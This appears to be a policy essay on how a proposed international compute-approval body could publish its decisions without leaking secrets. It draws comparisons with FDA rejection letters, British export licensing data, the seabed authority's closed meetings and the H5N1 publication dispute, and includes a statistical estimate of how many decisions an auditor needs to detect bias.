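When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For a long time it mostly kept these letters confidential until it approved the drug, and left companies to describe their own refusals. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for refusal, about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to start a review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

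In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 letters in a public database, but these were already public (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*). The FDA changed its practice that September, when it released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new ones promptly. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal information from the letters but leaves in the company's name.

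Companies seem to have become more open since then. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published the FDA's refusal letter when it announced the refusal, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. In July Ascelia Pharma first reported only that the FDA wanted more data and documents. Days after the FDA posted its letter to the company, Ascelia gave a fuller account and disputed some of the criticisms, PharmaVoice reports. But this evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ritu Baral, a stock analyst who likes the policy, told BioSpace that she had not yet seen a formal quantitative study of its effects.

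The FDA's real-time release of drug rejection letters has been on and off since an unnamed drug company challenged it in April 2026. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the company wanted notice before publication and ten days to contest it, and argued that the whole practice was unlawful. It also pointed to confidential details that the FDA had failed to remove from earlier letters (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*, 2026). The legal argument had some force because the FDA's own regulations forbid it to reveal that an application exists before approving it (Jungman, *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*, 2025).

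The FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters that month and resumed on July 10 with 14 of them (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). It redacted some so heavily that entire sections were unreadable. Galderma's announcement about its Botox competitor contained more information than the FDA's version of the letter. In October the agency restated its commitment to openness (FDA, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026). By November 12 it appeared to have paused the releases again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

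An approval body could avoid much of this by putting the duty to publish in its founding treaty. It would also need to pay for redaction. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later said the obstacle had been the staff needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections. If a compute body refused 500 jobs a year and each letter took two working days to redact, the work would occupy about five people.

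An auditor checking for favouritism needs records of both approvals and refusals. Refusal letters alone wouldn't expose it, because a favoured applicant may get an easy approval. EuroHPC's published totals cover awards but leave out refusals.

### Export licences in Britain and the United States

Britain publishes export licensing figures every quarter. In 2025 officials issued 10,416 standard licences and refused 501, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). Anyone who registers can download figures for a particular destination or type of goods, and an annual report gives figures on grounds for refusal and appeals, according to the government's *Strategic export controls licensing data*. The government publishes separate figures for Israel, a politically contested destination. On February 28, 2026, 168 standard licences for military goods and 171 for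 other goods were in force and not suspended, according to its *Israel export control licensing data*. Critics can use the published figures to question policy towards a country, but they would struggle to spot favouritism towards a company because the figures don't name exporters.

The US Commerce Department publishes totals too, but a 2018 law keeps individual applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The department also didn't publish its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Just Security argued that the department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what would resolve it. Secrecy therefore prevents even an honest official from proving that a decision was fair.

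Published totals can mislead without an explanation. British export licence refusals averaged 304 a year from 2008 to 2024 but reached at least 500 in each of the last three years. The UK government attributes the increase partly to tighter controls on military uses since May 2022, mainly because they now cover China. Readers who saw only the totals could mistake the increase for growing hostility to exporters.

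The money figures are more misleading, because exporters estimate the values themselves and some ask for far more than they expect to ship. The value of standard licences fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025. The UK government first put the 2025 figure at £9.7 billion and later corrected it, according to its *Note of corrections*. A compute body should publish the chip-hours that applicants used as well as those it approved, or its totals could be just as misleading.

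### How many decisions it takes to find a bias

Suppose a body approves 80% of jobs from one group of countries and 60% of equally safe jobs from another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of decisions needed from each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

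where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the approval rates and 7.85 follows from the auditor's two standards. Here that gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 decisions in each group.

The table shows how long this would take for a body that decides 30 large jobs a year, half from each group.

| Approval rates | Decisions needed in each group | Years of records |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 1.3 |
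| 80% and 60% | 80 | 5 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 19 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 29 |

If only five of the 30 jobs came from the group with the lower approval rate, detecting the gap between 80% and 60% approval would take nearly 11 years. By then the thresholds, the staff and most of the companies might have changed.

Differences in approval rates are much easier to detect when there are more decisions to compare. With 600 decisions for each of two countries, an auditor could detect a gap of about four percentage points between approval rates near 95%. Britain issued 622 ordinary permanent licences for China in 2025 and 523 for India, so its records allow this kind of comparison. A compute body's records on small jobs might allow it too.

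A gap could still come from one group proposing riskier jobs rather than from bias. Bias could also exist when rates are equal, since applicants who expect unfair treatment may not apply.

For large jobs, then, the reasons in individual cases matter more than the totals. If the body refused the Brazilian hospitals' tumour model because its training data was too broad, and approved an American company's model trained on similar data, those two decisions would be enough to justify demanding an explanation. The hospitals could cite the discrepancy on appeal, though it wouldn't prove favouritism.

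### The seabed authority's closed commission

Outsiders can't make such comparisons at the International Seabed Authority because its expert commission meets mostly in private. Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022) reported that a fifth of the commission's 30 members worked for mining contractors that year and that Germany was among those worried about the secrecy. The commission's chair does publish summaries, such as the *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026), which covers a two-week session that 33 members attended.

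Journalists have had trouble following even the Authority's wider negotiations. Eco-Business reports in *Scientists decry lack of transparency at deep-sea mining negotiations* that the editor of a seabed mining trade journal had access to three earlier meetings but then lost it because staff decided, under new standards, that the journal wasn't a genuine media outlet.

Closed meetings don't necessarily protect commercial information. In August 2022 The New York Times reported that the International Seabed Authority had given executives behind what became The Metals Company data on valuable areas it was reserving for developing countries. The Authority denied acting improperly. The public learned of the dispute from leaked documents and interviews, and more open records might have settled it years earlier.

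Ardron (2016) proposed making information public by default, publishing the contracts, and letting observers attend set parts of the commission's meetings. An approval body could adopt the same default and still close the part of a meeting that deals with a dangerous technique. It should also publish its reviewers' employers, since this reveals nothing about any workload.

### The bird flu papers

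Dangerous techniques are a stronger reason for secrecy than trade secrets. In late 2011 American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people infected with it but did not spread between humans. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use in place of people.

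The board advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, but it had no legal power to require this, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers and presented more data. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its benefits would take longer to arrive. The US government accepted the majority's advice in April (Collins, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins,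 M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, and both papers were published by June.

There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers, but this doesn't show that publishing them was safe, because few people have the skills to repeat the work. The vote shows that experts can read the same paper and disagree about whether it is dangerous, so a body's decisions about what to redact will be as open to dispute as its decisions about which jobs to approve.

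The board also found that nobody had a workable system for sharing sensitive details only with people who needed them. A compute body would need such a system before its first difficult case, so that it could warn other laboratories about a dangerous technique without telling everyone. It would have more time than the board did, because it would see the plans before the work began.

The board's report is a good model for publishing a sensitive decision. It gives the vote and both sides' reasons in a few pages without listing the mutations. A compute body could write that a model would probably help someone make a virus more contagious, without describing the training method.

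### Publishing the rules

An approval body can publish its rules, such as its compute thresholds, deadlines and grounds for refusal, without revealing anything about particular applicants. Britain publishes the full list of goods that need an export licence, even though weapons makers can also use it to learn which goods governments worry about. Without the list, exporters wouldn't know when to apply.

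A list of approved techniques, like the whitelist in the 2025 draft agreement, is safer to publish than a list of banned ones. But if a well-known technique disappears from the list, readers will guess that reviewers now consider it dangerous. The body could make removals less obvious by updating the list on fixed dates and changing several entries at once. Publishing a newly approved technique would also reveal a company's idea to its rivals, so the body might list the technique under a code number until the technique becomes public.

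Published rules make it harder for officials to invent a reason for refusal, but they don't show whether officials apply the rules equally.

### Five ways to open the decisions

| Option | Bias it could expose | What it would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Different treatment of similar jobs, including easy approvals | Trade secrets, military work and dangerous techniques |
| Redacted reasons | Inconsistent grounds for refusal, unless officials redact the evidence | That a project exists, and some clues about its methods |
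| Delayed release | The same as full publication, but too late for many applicants | Old trade secrets; techniques that may still be dangerous |
| Totals only | Large gaps between groups with many applications | Very little, unless a group has only one or two applicants |
| Auditors from rival states | Almost any kind, including misuse of secret evidence | Potentially everything, but only to the auditors' governments |

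Full publication could work for applicants who agree to it, such as a public hospital that plans to release its model anyway, but it would be reckless for the largest training runs.

Redaction works only if officials can't use it to hide their own mistakes. According to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the European Medicines Agency makes companies justify each redaction they want on commercial grounds, then decides for itself whether to allow it. The experts it describes also want the FDA to set a deadline for publishing each letter, and to add a short neutral summary when redactions make the letter unreadable. A compute body could use both ideas, and have an appeal judge check any redaction that officials make on security grounds.

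Delaying publication protects trade secrets better than it protects the public. A developer's methods may be of little use to competitors after two years. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips each year, so many more people could copy it by then. The body should therefore release commercial details after a fixed period but review dangerous details separately.

Published totals can identify an applicant when numbers are small. If a country has only one company able to train a frontier model, a table showing one refusal of such a job from that country reveals that the company was refused. Combining several countries or years would protect the company's identity but could also hide any bias in the decisions.

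American and Chinese auditors would each have a strong motive to look hard for favours to the other country's developers. Neither would have much reason to defend Brazil, so at least one auditor should come from a country without a leading AI developer. The auditors could read the files on site without making copies, though they could still remember a competitor's method and report it at home. Under the 2025 draft, the American and Chinese governments would already receive this information, so auditors from those two countries could tell them little that was new.

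The public would have to trust the auditors, but the auditors could publish how many files they read for each group of countries and how many of those decisions they thought unjustified. The body could publish redacted reasons for ordinary jobs within a month. Auditors could read every file for a few dozen large runs a year, which would be far quicker than waiting five years for the statistics.
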